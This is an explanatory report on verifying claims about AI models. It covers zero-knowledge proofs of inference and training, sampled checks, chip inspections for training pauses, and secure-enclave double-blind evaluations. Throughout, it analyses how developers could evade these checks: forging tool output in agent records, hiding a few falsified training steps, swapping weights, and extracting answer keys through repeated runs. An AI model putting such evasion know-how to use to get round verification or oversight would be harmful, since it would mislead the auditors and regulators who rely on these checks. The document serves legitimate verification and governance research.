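| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights? |
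|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s | – | – | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Not stated | 16-core CPU | 22 s | – | – | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion active) | 24 requests of 1,024 | One H100 | 223 s for all 24 | 19 MB per request | 17 s on 24 CPU threads | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s on one CPU core | No |
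| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s on one CPU core | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30.5 billion (3.3 billion active) | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85 s | 106 MiB | 20 s on one CPU core | No |

Dashes mark figures that Solberg's comparison leaves out.

Solberg timed Sable on random prompts followed by 16 generated tokens. A prompt of ordinary English text took the same time to within a fifth of a second. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, excluding the roughly 24 minutes needed to compile the software once on each new machine.

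Sable's proofs are large, from 106 to 477 MiB across the three models that Solberg tested. In the smallest Qwen2.5-32B proof, more than half of the 135 MiB is committed data that the verifier requested at random positions. An auditor could handle a file of that size, but a company could hardly attach one to every reply. Solberg plans to add a second, small proof that the checking program accepted the first, so that only the second has to be sent. Solberg has built the part that handles hashing and estimates that it would add about 6% to the main proof's time, but has not built the rest, including the masking.

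FlashProve already has the masking and much smaller proofs. Its 223 seconds are for a batch of 24 requests, or about nine seconds each. A single request proved alone takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing method for checking a model's answers. The prover needs one GPU with 80 GB of memory and, Help Net Security reports, about 290 GB of ordinary memory, because it loads the model's weights one layer at a time. A commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests. The developer then has to make a new one, presumably because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights.

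Infobae, citing Anthropic's own report, compares FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, while FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second.

FlashProve also has tighter limits than Sable. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only on mixture-of-experts models. By default, each proof covers the model's whole computation on that text but checks only the choice of the next token. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that it accepts a truncated reply as a complete one.

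Proving one token is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, but not enough to show that a model wrote a dangerous text. A developer could write the text, feed it to the model as context, and truthfully prove that the model chose the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply. Ticong reports that the researchers measured no difference in speed, which makes sense because the proof has to cover the computation at every position anyway. But the setting uses a looser rule, which accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice.

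*NANOZK* divides the work by proving each layer of a model separately, which should let several machines share one proof. Start-ups also report fast provers, but with less evidence. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers Attestable, which announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and wrote that it had solved a problem others considered impossible. Attestable's technical post describes early results on one H100, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and integer arithmetic for the matrix products. Infobae, again drawing on Anthropic's report, gives the company's claimed speed as 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model. It also notes that Attestable has not published its code. Nobody outside the company can confirm those numbers yet.

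### How much more than ordinary use?

The overhead of a zero-knowledge proof depends on the baseline used for running the model without one. Solberg's headline range of 41 to 50 times compares Sable with Solberg's own software running the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B. The overhead is about 90 times when the baseline is faster standard software running an 8-bit floating-point version. For FlashProve, Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times overall and 94 times at the heaviest load.

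These comparisons are mostly based on the time a model takes to read text. Writing text takes longer, because the model needs each token before it can compute the next, whereas it can read all the tokens together. A proof takes about as long in either case, since the prover already has the finished text and can cover every position in one pass.

The multiple should therefore be smaller for tests with long written answers. Solberg's software writes about 430 tokens a second when it handles 32 requests together, so 4,096 tokens take roughly ten seconds of GPU time. The proof takes 92.5 seconds, about nine or ten times as long. This rough estimate combines two separate measurements, but it suggests that the headline figures overstate the extra computing time for the long answers that an evaluator of dangerous skills would often want.

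### The integer version gives different answers

Solberg compared the next-token predictions of the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with those of the original on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The integer version's first choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Two common 8-bit formats, which companies use to run models cheaply, matched at 95.5% and 93.9%.

If the two versions disagreed independently at about one position in seven, a ten-token reply would match from start to finish about 23% of the time, and a 50-token reply less than once in a thousand. Real replies probably match more often, since the versions should disagree most where several words would fit equally well. FlashProve's integer model is closer to the original, differing at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

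Test scores fall much less, because a model can word an answer differently and still get it right. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the integer versions of Solberg's three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points below the originals. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, they scored 0.6 to 1.7 points lower.

On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B solved 23 fewer problems than the original, but 85 individual results changed. The original solved 54 problems that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the original missed. Small rounding differences also changed how the model approached the questions. The integer version began 527 of its answers in a rambling, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

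Solberg traced part of the gap to Sable's use of 8 bits to store the numbers a model compares to decide how much attention to give each earlier word. Storing them in 12 bits would remove 37% of the gap for Qwen2.5-32B, measured by how well the model predicts text, but would multiply the proving time by an estimated 1.3 at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 at 16,384.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A developer trying to show that a model is safe could benefit from an inaccurate integer version, because a weaker copy would fail more of the dangerous tasks. For a developer reporting a hazardous finding, the risk is that the original scores just above a danger threshold and the copy scores below it. If the copy does cross the threshold, that is decent evidence that the original would too, because the integer version scored below the original on both tests in all of Solberg's comparisons.

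Outsiders also need a reason to believe that the integer version came from the model in question. If the model's weights are public, anyone can rerun Solberg's conversion program and compare the commitments. If the weights are secret, only the developer can do this, and Sable's proof covers only the integer version, not its connection to the original model. A developer could avoid this problem by running the integer version in its own products. Solberg's software generates text about as fast as the 8-bit floating-point version when serving one request at a time, and at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 together. The slowdown is larger for reading long prompts, which is 2.7 times slower with 32 requests.

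### What cheaper checks give up

Most of the cheaper methods check only a sample of the computation, and a sample catches large changes much more reliably than small ones.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The server records every step of the model's computation in a Merkle tree, then reveals the entries along a few randomly chosen paths through it. On the image classifier ResNet-18 and on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. But the revealed entries are internal values of the model, so they could leak information about weights the developer wants to keep secret.

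If a developer alters 20 tokens of a 2,000-token answer to produce a frightening result, a verifier that checks 100 tokens at random would miss all 20 more than a third of the time. A provider that secretly runs a cheaper model for the whole answer would almost certainly fail the same check, because most of the computation would be wrong. Sampling therefore works well against the kind of cheating that worries paying customers.

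Song states in FlashProve-Next that, under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. The defaults are meant to catch providers who want to save money, and Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against. Those changes are the main worry for a hazardous finding, because the developer could have written almost half of a weapon recipe attributed to the model.

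If half of the computation is wrong, each random sample has a one-in-two chance of missing the error, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2<sup>−105</sup>. Song allows a cheat 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, which leaves a chance of about 2<sup>−41</sup> that one succeeds. FlashProve-Next runs three such sets of samples, 315 in total. Lowering the default limit on undetected errors from half of the computation to a tenth would take 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving.

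FlashProve-Next is supposed to cover the floating-point model that a company runs, accepting differences small enough to come from rounding, so the company would not need an integer version. Song reports no false alarms in 1.85 million checked blocks of matrix arithmetic across five models. But proving is still slow in Song's preprint. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, under a weaker security setting than the default. Song also mentions sampled-layer proofs, which cover only some of a model's layers. These take less computation than full proofs but still need an integer version, and the existing prototype does not hide the weights.

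Some methods use no proof. *TOPLOC* instead stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. In its experiments, the fingerprints detected every change to the prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, the verifier has to run the model to compare fingerprints, so it needs the weights, and an evaluator with the weights could repeat the test instead.

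*Maverick* (unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, though tested on it) keeps the weights on the server and lets the client check the large matrix products as they arrive. The server does no work beyond running the model. For Llama 4, with about 400 GB of weights, the client stores 3.3 GB, including random combinations of the weights for use in the checks. The checks depend on random values that the server doesn't know. They convince the client, but the client can't use them to convince anyone else, for the same reason that a recording of the coloured-ball game would convince nobody. This might suit a single evaluator who took part in the test, but not a developer who needs to convince a sceptical public.

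### The bill for a test

Suppose an evaluator's test has 1,000 questions, and each question and its answer total 4,096 tokens. Proving them one at a time with Sable would take about 26 GPU-hours and cost about $64. Sable can also put four sequences into one proof, which shares the work on the weights among them. FlashProve would be even cheaper, but only for question-answer pairs that fit in 1,024 tokens.

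| | Sable, one question per proof | Sable, four per proof | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| GPU time | 25.7 hours | 17.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Cost at $2.50 an hour | $64 | $44 | $6.50 |
| Size of all the proofs | 141 GB | 63 GB | 19 GB |
| Checking time on one CPU core | 5.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Hides the weights? | No | No | Yes |

Solberg found the price of $2.50 an hour for Sable's GPU, and an H100 may cost more. The totals also leave out the cost of grading the answers. A model with ten times as many active parameters would cost roughly ten times as much if the proving rate stayed the same, although it might not fit on the same hardware. All of these costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model.

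Sable can handle long answers, but its proofs leak information about the model's weights, as the last row shows. Roughly 19,000 proofs are enough to recover every weight, and 19 tests of 1,000 questions would produce that many if each question were proved separately. With four questions in each proof, it would take about 76 tests. A developer might accept that risk for one test if only a trusted auditor saw the proofs, but it couldn't publish them year after year. A private version of Sable, which would mask the proofs, might take only about 3% more work if Dalal's claim for similar proofs also held here. Solberg says the masking techniques are each standard, but that combining them with Sable's design needs its own analysis.

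### Long agent runs

Many of the most worrying AI abilities don't appear in a single answer. An AI agent may spend hours reading code, running commands and trying again to chain several software flaws into one attack, and this can use millions of tokens. The longest sequence Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the GPU ran out of memory almost immediately.

Proving time also grows faster than sequence length. Four sequences of 4,096 tokens in one proof took 253 seconds, while one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same amount of text, took 398 seconds. The model compares each token with every earlier one, so the single long sequence requires about four times as many comparisons. Solberg's three timings fit a pattern of a fixed time plus a time per token and a time per comparison. Extending that pattern gives about 19 minutes for 32,768 tokens, nearly four hours for 131,072, and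 nine days for a million. At $2.50 an hour, nine days is about $550. A determined developer would pay that, but first someone has to build a prover that can spread the work over many GPUs.

An agent also alternates between writing commands and reading their results, while Sable's statement covers one prompt followed by one reply. Proving each step separately would mean proving all the earlier text again each time. By the same pattern, a run of 50 steps that grows steadily to 16,384 tokens would take about 2.6 GPU-hours to prove this way, compared with under seven minutes for a single proof of the whole run. A statement that marked which tokens the model wrote could probably allow that single proof.

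Agents raise two further problems that faster hardware wouldn't solve. The first is that the proof covers an integer version of the model, while developers usually discover a dangerous ability in the floating-point version. A developer can't prove the original run afterwards, because the integer version would have chosen a different token at some point. In a short answer this may only change the wording, but in an agent run, one different command can produce a different result from the computer and change everything that follows. The developer would have to repeat the experiment with the integer version until the attack worked again. This is legitimate if the claim is only that the model can carry out the attack, but a claim that it succeeds half the time has to count the failed runs as well.

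The other problem is that a proof about the model shows that it wrote certain commands after reading certain results, but not that a real machine produced those results. Song lists the truth of outside tools' output as something FlashProve-Next does not cover, and the same gap exists in any proof that treats the results as part of the prompt. A developer could type "access granted" into the record, and the proof would still be valid. Either the proof would also have to cover the target software running every command in the attack, or outsiders would need a separate reason to trust the machine on which the attack took place.

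## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

The proofs described so far start from finished weights. They can show what a model does, but a sceptic who hears about a hazardous finding may also ask how the developer trained the model.

Claims about data cover which text the developer used and, especially, which text it left out, such as the answers to a hazard test. Claims about computation cover the scale of training. A developer that reports a danger at a certain scale gives its competitors a reason to stop below that scale, but only if it reports the scale truthfully. The developer may also need to show that it didn't give the model special training to produce the alarming result. This is the hardest claim to prove, because it covers everything that happened to the weights between their random starting values and the test. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023)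 adds claims about training settings, such as how much of the run used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

### Re-running parts of the training

Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers already save at regular intervals during a long training run. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the developer also records which data it used to reach each checkpoint, along with details such as the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A checker picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the later one.

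When a checker re-runs training from one checkpoint to the next, the resulting weights never match the reported ones exactly, because chips round differently from run to run. The checker therefore has to allow some error. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) divides this error by the distance the weights moved between the two checkpoints. If the weights moved 10 units and the re-run ends 0.1 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is 1%.

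Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the checker re-runs only a sample of the segments between checkpoints. Like sampled checks on a model's answers, this catches widespread cheating far more reliably than it catches a few false segments.

Jia and colleagues designed the method to settle who owned a model, and it only had to stop cheats who spent less computation than an honest developer. Other researchers soon found ways to pass the check with a false record. A developer could choose convenient starting weights instead of random ones, or choose data that steered the weights towards values it had already picked. It could also join the records of two different runs and hide whatever happened in between.

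Choi and colleagues added two defences. In their scheme, the developer hashes every item of training data, combines the hashes with a short number of its choice and hashes the result. The final hash determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in the data gives a completely different order, so the developer can't design its data around the weights the model will have later in training.

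The other defence relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. This advantage peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades, so the checker measures the model's error on a small sample of each segment's data at neighbouring checkpoints and looks for the peak. If the developer invented a checkpoint, the peak is missing. With a 1% sample, these tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and the checker can re-run training only for segments that look suspicious.

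Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, whose developers had published the exact order of their training data. On GPT-2, the tests could detect joined runs, invented checkpoints, and cases where a developer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data.

Undeclared extra data is much harder to detect, because the checker can't test whether the model has memorized text that the checker doesn't have. Re-running a segment of training revealed an extra 5% of data from a different source, but the checker has to pick the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

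These gaps are serious for a hazardous finding, since a developer might be able to stage one with a little extra training on the right text. The checker also has to see the weights and the data, and needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. That could convince an auditor, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

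### Proving every step

Peng and colleagues define verifiable training as a proof that the new weights came from running a declared procedure on committed data. A zero-knowledge proof would let anyone check this without seeing the weights or the data.

In each training step, the developer runs the model forward on a batch of text and measures the error, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts the weights. The proof must cover all of this and show that the weights coming out of one step are the ones going into the next. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, one to carry the error to the previous layer and one to find how to change the weights. A proof of a training step therefore has to cover about three times as much matrix arithmetic as a proof of the model's answers on the same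 text.

Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves complete training steps for neural networks. According to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT*, Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one step for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take over 100 days. VGG-11 is about 40,000 times smaller than the largest model in the previous section.

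Later work proved training steps for bigger models by training only a small part of each model. VeriLoRA (2026) covers a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Proving one step for a model with 13 billion parameters took about 250 seconds, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. A thousand steps would take about 69 hours on one GPU. A developer that found a danger only after a short round of fine-tuning could perhaps have time to prove which data it had used for that round, but not how it had made the original model.

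### What a whole run would cost

The training figures for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, are public. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put its training run at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the total implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

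The fastest recent systems for proving a model's answers need about half a trillionth of a second per parameter per token. If that rate held for a model this size, proving one 4,096-token sequence would take about 14 minutes of GPU time and cost 58 cents at $2.50 an hour.

| | One 4,096-token answer | The whole training run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4,096 | 15.6 trillion |
| Arithmetic per token | 1 | 3 |
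| GPU time to prove | 14 minutes | 2.6 billion hours |
| Cost at $2.50 an hour | $0.58 | $6.6 billion |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that training the model cost between $60 million and $120 million. Proving the run would cost more than 50 times as much and would occupy the 16,384 GPUs that trained the model for about 18 years. Even this estimate understates the cost, because it leaves out the weight updates and the new commitment to all 405 billion weights after every step, whereas a test requires only one commitment. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite, put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times.

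These proofs also work only on an integer version of the model. A developer can repeat a test on that version for a few dollars, but it can't afford to repeat a $100 million training run in integer arithmetic just to produce a proof. Even if it could, the new run would produce different weights, so the proof wouldn't apply to the model in which the developer found the danger.

### A cheaper proof that skips the training

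*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but it avoids these costs by proving the model's performance instead of its training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's error in predicting the next word. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, then proves that those weights, run through the declared architecture on that text, give the claimed result. The developer can also prove that the model does better than an earlier committed version.

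The proof doesn't show which data the developer trained on, how many steps it took or how much computation it used. A developer that copied someone else's weights could produce the same proof. Peng and colleagues call this kind of proof verifiable testing.

The reported times cover fourteen model configurations, from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, on 512 tokens of text. Proving took about 16 seconds for the smallest, 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for the largest. Checking took less than half a second. These figures come from adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, some of them interpolated, rather than from timing complete proofs for trained models. *zkLLMPoT* compares them favourably with Kaizen's time for one training step, but the two systems prove different things.

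This kind of proof could still give some evidence about training data. Models tend to have unusually low error on text they have memorized, and *zkLLMPoT* lists this as one measure an auditor could choose. The auditor could ask for the model's error on the questions and answers of a hazard test and on newly written ones of the same difficulty. A much lower error on the old ones would suggest that they were in the training data. Similar error on both would be weaker evidence that the developer had not trained on the test, because the developer might have used paraphrases.

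### Spot checks on a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training recipe, the starting weights and the dataset. During training, it publishes Merkle roots for six sets of internal values in each layer at every step. In the strongest version, the auditor installs a device that hashes traffic between the machines, so the auditor has a record that the developer didn't produce. Once the developer can no longer change the published record, the auditor picks steps and positions at random. The developer re-runs those steps from stored weights and proves that the selected values follow from the recipe.

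The weights, data and recipe stay secret, and the proof checks the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so the developer doesn't need an integer version of the computation. The proof is feasible because it checks only a sample of the matrix entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking every matrix entry in one step of a 405-billion-parameter run would take 5.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> elementary constraints. At the proving speed they assume, 1,024 GPUs would need about 174 years to prove that step. Sampling about 4,600 entries from most of the large matrix products would cut this to about seven hours.

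They aim to slow training by only a single-digit percentage, but they have tested only parts of the system:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making GPUs give repeatable results | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing, with an existing method | 1.6% to 3.3% | Benchmark |
| Slowdown from hashing, with a better method | 0.5% to 1.5% | Projected |
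| Total slowdown at 405 billion parameters | About 2% to 10% | Projected |
| Proof of one full training step at that size | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Projected |
| Mixed audit of a 100,000-step run | About $326,000 | Projected |
| Time to build a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The measured slowdown grew with the length of the training text, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, so it could reach 10% or more with longer texts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has proved the backward pass of a full language model in its native floating-point arithmetic, and call this the riskiest step in their plan. Their design also excludes reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres and mixture-of-experts models. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, so for now a developer couldn't use both on the same model.

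The design is better at checking how much computation was used than at ruling out special training. Each step's proof can update a running count of operations and show that the total is still below a declared limit. Extra steps would create extra network traffic, which the auditor could detect by counting. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of its batches would come from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would detect this with 99% probability.

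An audit is more likely to miss a small amount of special training. If a developer falsified 100 of 100,000 steps, an audit of 1,000 random steps would miss all of them about 37% of the time. If the developer falsified only one step, the same audit would miss it 99% of the time. At $14,000 for each full step, that audit would cost $14 million, while the $326,000 version includes only ten full steps.

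The developer could also declare a dataset that contains the test answers and train on it exactly as declared, and every proof would be valid. To deal with this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed data and proving how much of it the classifier flags. But if the classifier flagged none of 10,000 sampled documents, the auditor could be 95% confident only that it would flag fewer than about 0.03% of the whole dataset. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be about 300,000 documents, far more than a developer would need to teach a model the answers to one test.

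### Proving that no training took place

A proof of training shows that a computation happened. It can't confirm that a developer is keeping to an announced pause, because it doesn't rule out other runs. The developer could prove every step of a run that ended in March and start another run on a second cluster in April. The second run wouldn't contradict any published commitment, because the developer chooses what to commit to.

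Shavit therefore proposes accounting for the chips. At random moments, software built into each AI chip would save a hash of the weights in the chip's memory, so that the owner couldn't swap in harmless weights just before a scheduled check. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For every hash they found, the owner would have to supply the record of a permitted run, which the inspectors would check with methods like Proof-of-Learning. A hash that the owner couldn't explain would be evidence of a hidden run. Governments would also track chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

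Shavit expects that inspectors could check the hashes from serving models in a similar way, so a paused developer could keep serving its existing models. The hashes would have to match weights the developer declared before the pause.

Large runs are the easiest to catch because they occupy the most chips. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month, if the owner has 100,000 H100s and each chip saves a hash about every ten days:

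| Size of the forbidden run | Inspections per year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 60 |

Five inspections a month would be enough to police a pause on the largest training runs. But Shavit says the scheme can't detect small-scale training, so it could miss fine-tuning by a developer that had promised to stop all work on a dangerous model. Other gaps include chips that companies bought before the necessary security features existed, and chips that governments exempt for other scientific work or for teaching. An owner with physical access can also defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to look for signs of tampering. Shavit estimates that an international body would need about 232 inspectors to cover 10 million chips worldwide and catch runs of about 10<sup>25</sup>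 operations, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite more recent proposals, from 2025, for extra chips that would monitor an AI processor's memory or network connection. They object that a few manufacturers control the hardware, making it a poor basis for agreements between rival states, and that new verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Their own network device could probably help verify a pause in training sooner, because large training runs produce regular traffic between machines, and an auditor could confirm that this traffic had stopped. However, the device can't detect training that stays within one machine, and it covers only clusters where the auditor has installed it. To rule out a run elsewhere, the auditor would still need to know where the developer's other chips are.

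## What can an auditor establish inside a secure enclave?

An auditor can test a secret model inside a secure enclave with little more computation than running the model normally takes, whereas a zero-knowledge proof takes tens of times as much. The enclave can also run the original floating-point model, so nobody has to convert it to integers. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, as researchers demonstrated in 2025, everyone with physical access to the server.

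### How a chip identifies its software

The owner of a rented computer could read the renter's data, or could run a different program and return false results (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). An enclave addresses both risks with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor.

The processor derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Everything else depends on this step. If the chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it signs certificates with, a valid signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

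The processor encrypts everything an enclave keeps in memory with a separate key, which it generates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. The machine's owner can still copy the memory or remove the disk, but can't decrypt the contents of either.

The user also needs to know which software is handling the data. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. Changing a single line of code in any layer changes that layer's hash, which engineers call its measurement.

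The processor then signs an attestation, a report that lists the measurements. The report must include a random number that the user supplied beforehand, so the operator can't reuse a report from before it changed the software. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup. Only that enclave can read data encrypted with this key, which stops an operator from showing the user a genuine report from one machine and collecting the data on another.

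A measurement is only a hash, so the user needs a way to connect it to source code that people have read. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date, and the hashes then differ too. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. Users don't all have to check this themselves, because if an operator substitutes different software, one honest person can expose it by compiling the source and publishing the mismatch.

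The user sends secret data only after checking that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the report contains the right random number and that every measurement matches.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal firmware, because their source code is secret. Trask and colleagues point out that the attestation report shows which version is running, so a user can refuse old versions with known flaws. Every customer also gets the same firmware, which makes it hard for an operator to give one victim a special version.

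The layers above have to be safe as well as genuine. If the enclave's operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the processor signed the report and change the code. Enclaves therefore run stripped-down systems with no remote login, keyboard or screen. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains more generally that attestation shows which code the enclave loaded, but that code may still be wrong.

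### Two millionaires

The enclave described so far protects one user from the owner of the computer. Testing a secret model with secret questions involves two users, who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues introduce this problem with a standard puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much money they have.

One of the two millionaires starts an enclave with a short open-source program. The program accepts a bank balance from each of them, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check the attestation before sending their balances. Either can start the enclave, because whoever does can switch it off but can't see inside.

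The program must not allow repeated comparisons, or one millionaire could enter a series of invented balances and close in on the other's real one. Thirty comparisons would be enough to find any fortune below a billion dollars to the nearest dollar. The enclave also cannot check whether either balance is true, so a millionaire who overstates their balance may well win.

Both problems also arise with AI models. A developer allowed unlimited runs of a secret test could change the model's answer to one question at a time and work out the answer key from the scores. If a developer loads weights from a different model, the enclave will run the test correctly but on the wrong model.

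### From bank balances to a model and a test

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer puts the weights into the enclave, the evaluator puts in the questions, and neither sees the other's input.

The millionaires could agree on the program because both could read all of it. A developer may not want to show an evaluator the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues note that even secret code consists mostly of small, public operations, such as adding two lists of numbers with a standard AI library. In their approach, each side can hide parts of its code, and the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't either.

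This protects the questions better than the result. Hidden code that uses only approved arithmetic could still recognize a question about pathogens and change the answer. An evaluator worried about that needs to read the code, or at least enough of it to see that nothing alters the model's answers.

PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the procedure. Each side can first upload a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one. Both sides then upload the real material and review each other's code. The enclave runs only what both sides have approved, and they decide beforehand who gets the result.

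The design follows a framework called structured transparency, which Trask and others proposed in 2020. It treats the sharing of information as several separate problems:

- keeping the inputs private
- limiting what the output gives away
- checking that the inputs are what their owners claim
- checking that the output came from the agreed computation
- deciding who can change the rules

Enclaves are good at hiding the inputs and showing which computation produced the output. How much the output reveals depends on the program. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries at most about ten bits, too little to reveal much about the weights or the questions, while thousands of pages of the model's answers could reveal a great deal. PySyft's approval rule prevents either side from changing the arrangement alone. But nothing in the enclave can guarantee that the inputs are genuine.

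### A rehearsal in 2024

In 2024 OpenMined tried the procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. Both organisations used public material instead of real secrets. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, and the institute contributed five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a run on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support enclaves. With everyone involved on one call, agreeing on the computation and carrying it out took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest proposing, reading and approving code.

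The test was too small to show anything about GPT-2, and the write-up gives no score. The test mainly showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out. However, the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Participants found the process too technical and asked for something like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestation.

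### The first test with real secrets

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (27 August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model this way. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google calls frontier-class, although it is the lightweight version of Gemini 2.5.

Two groups tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

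The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100, both in their protected modes. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

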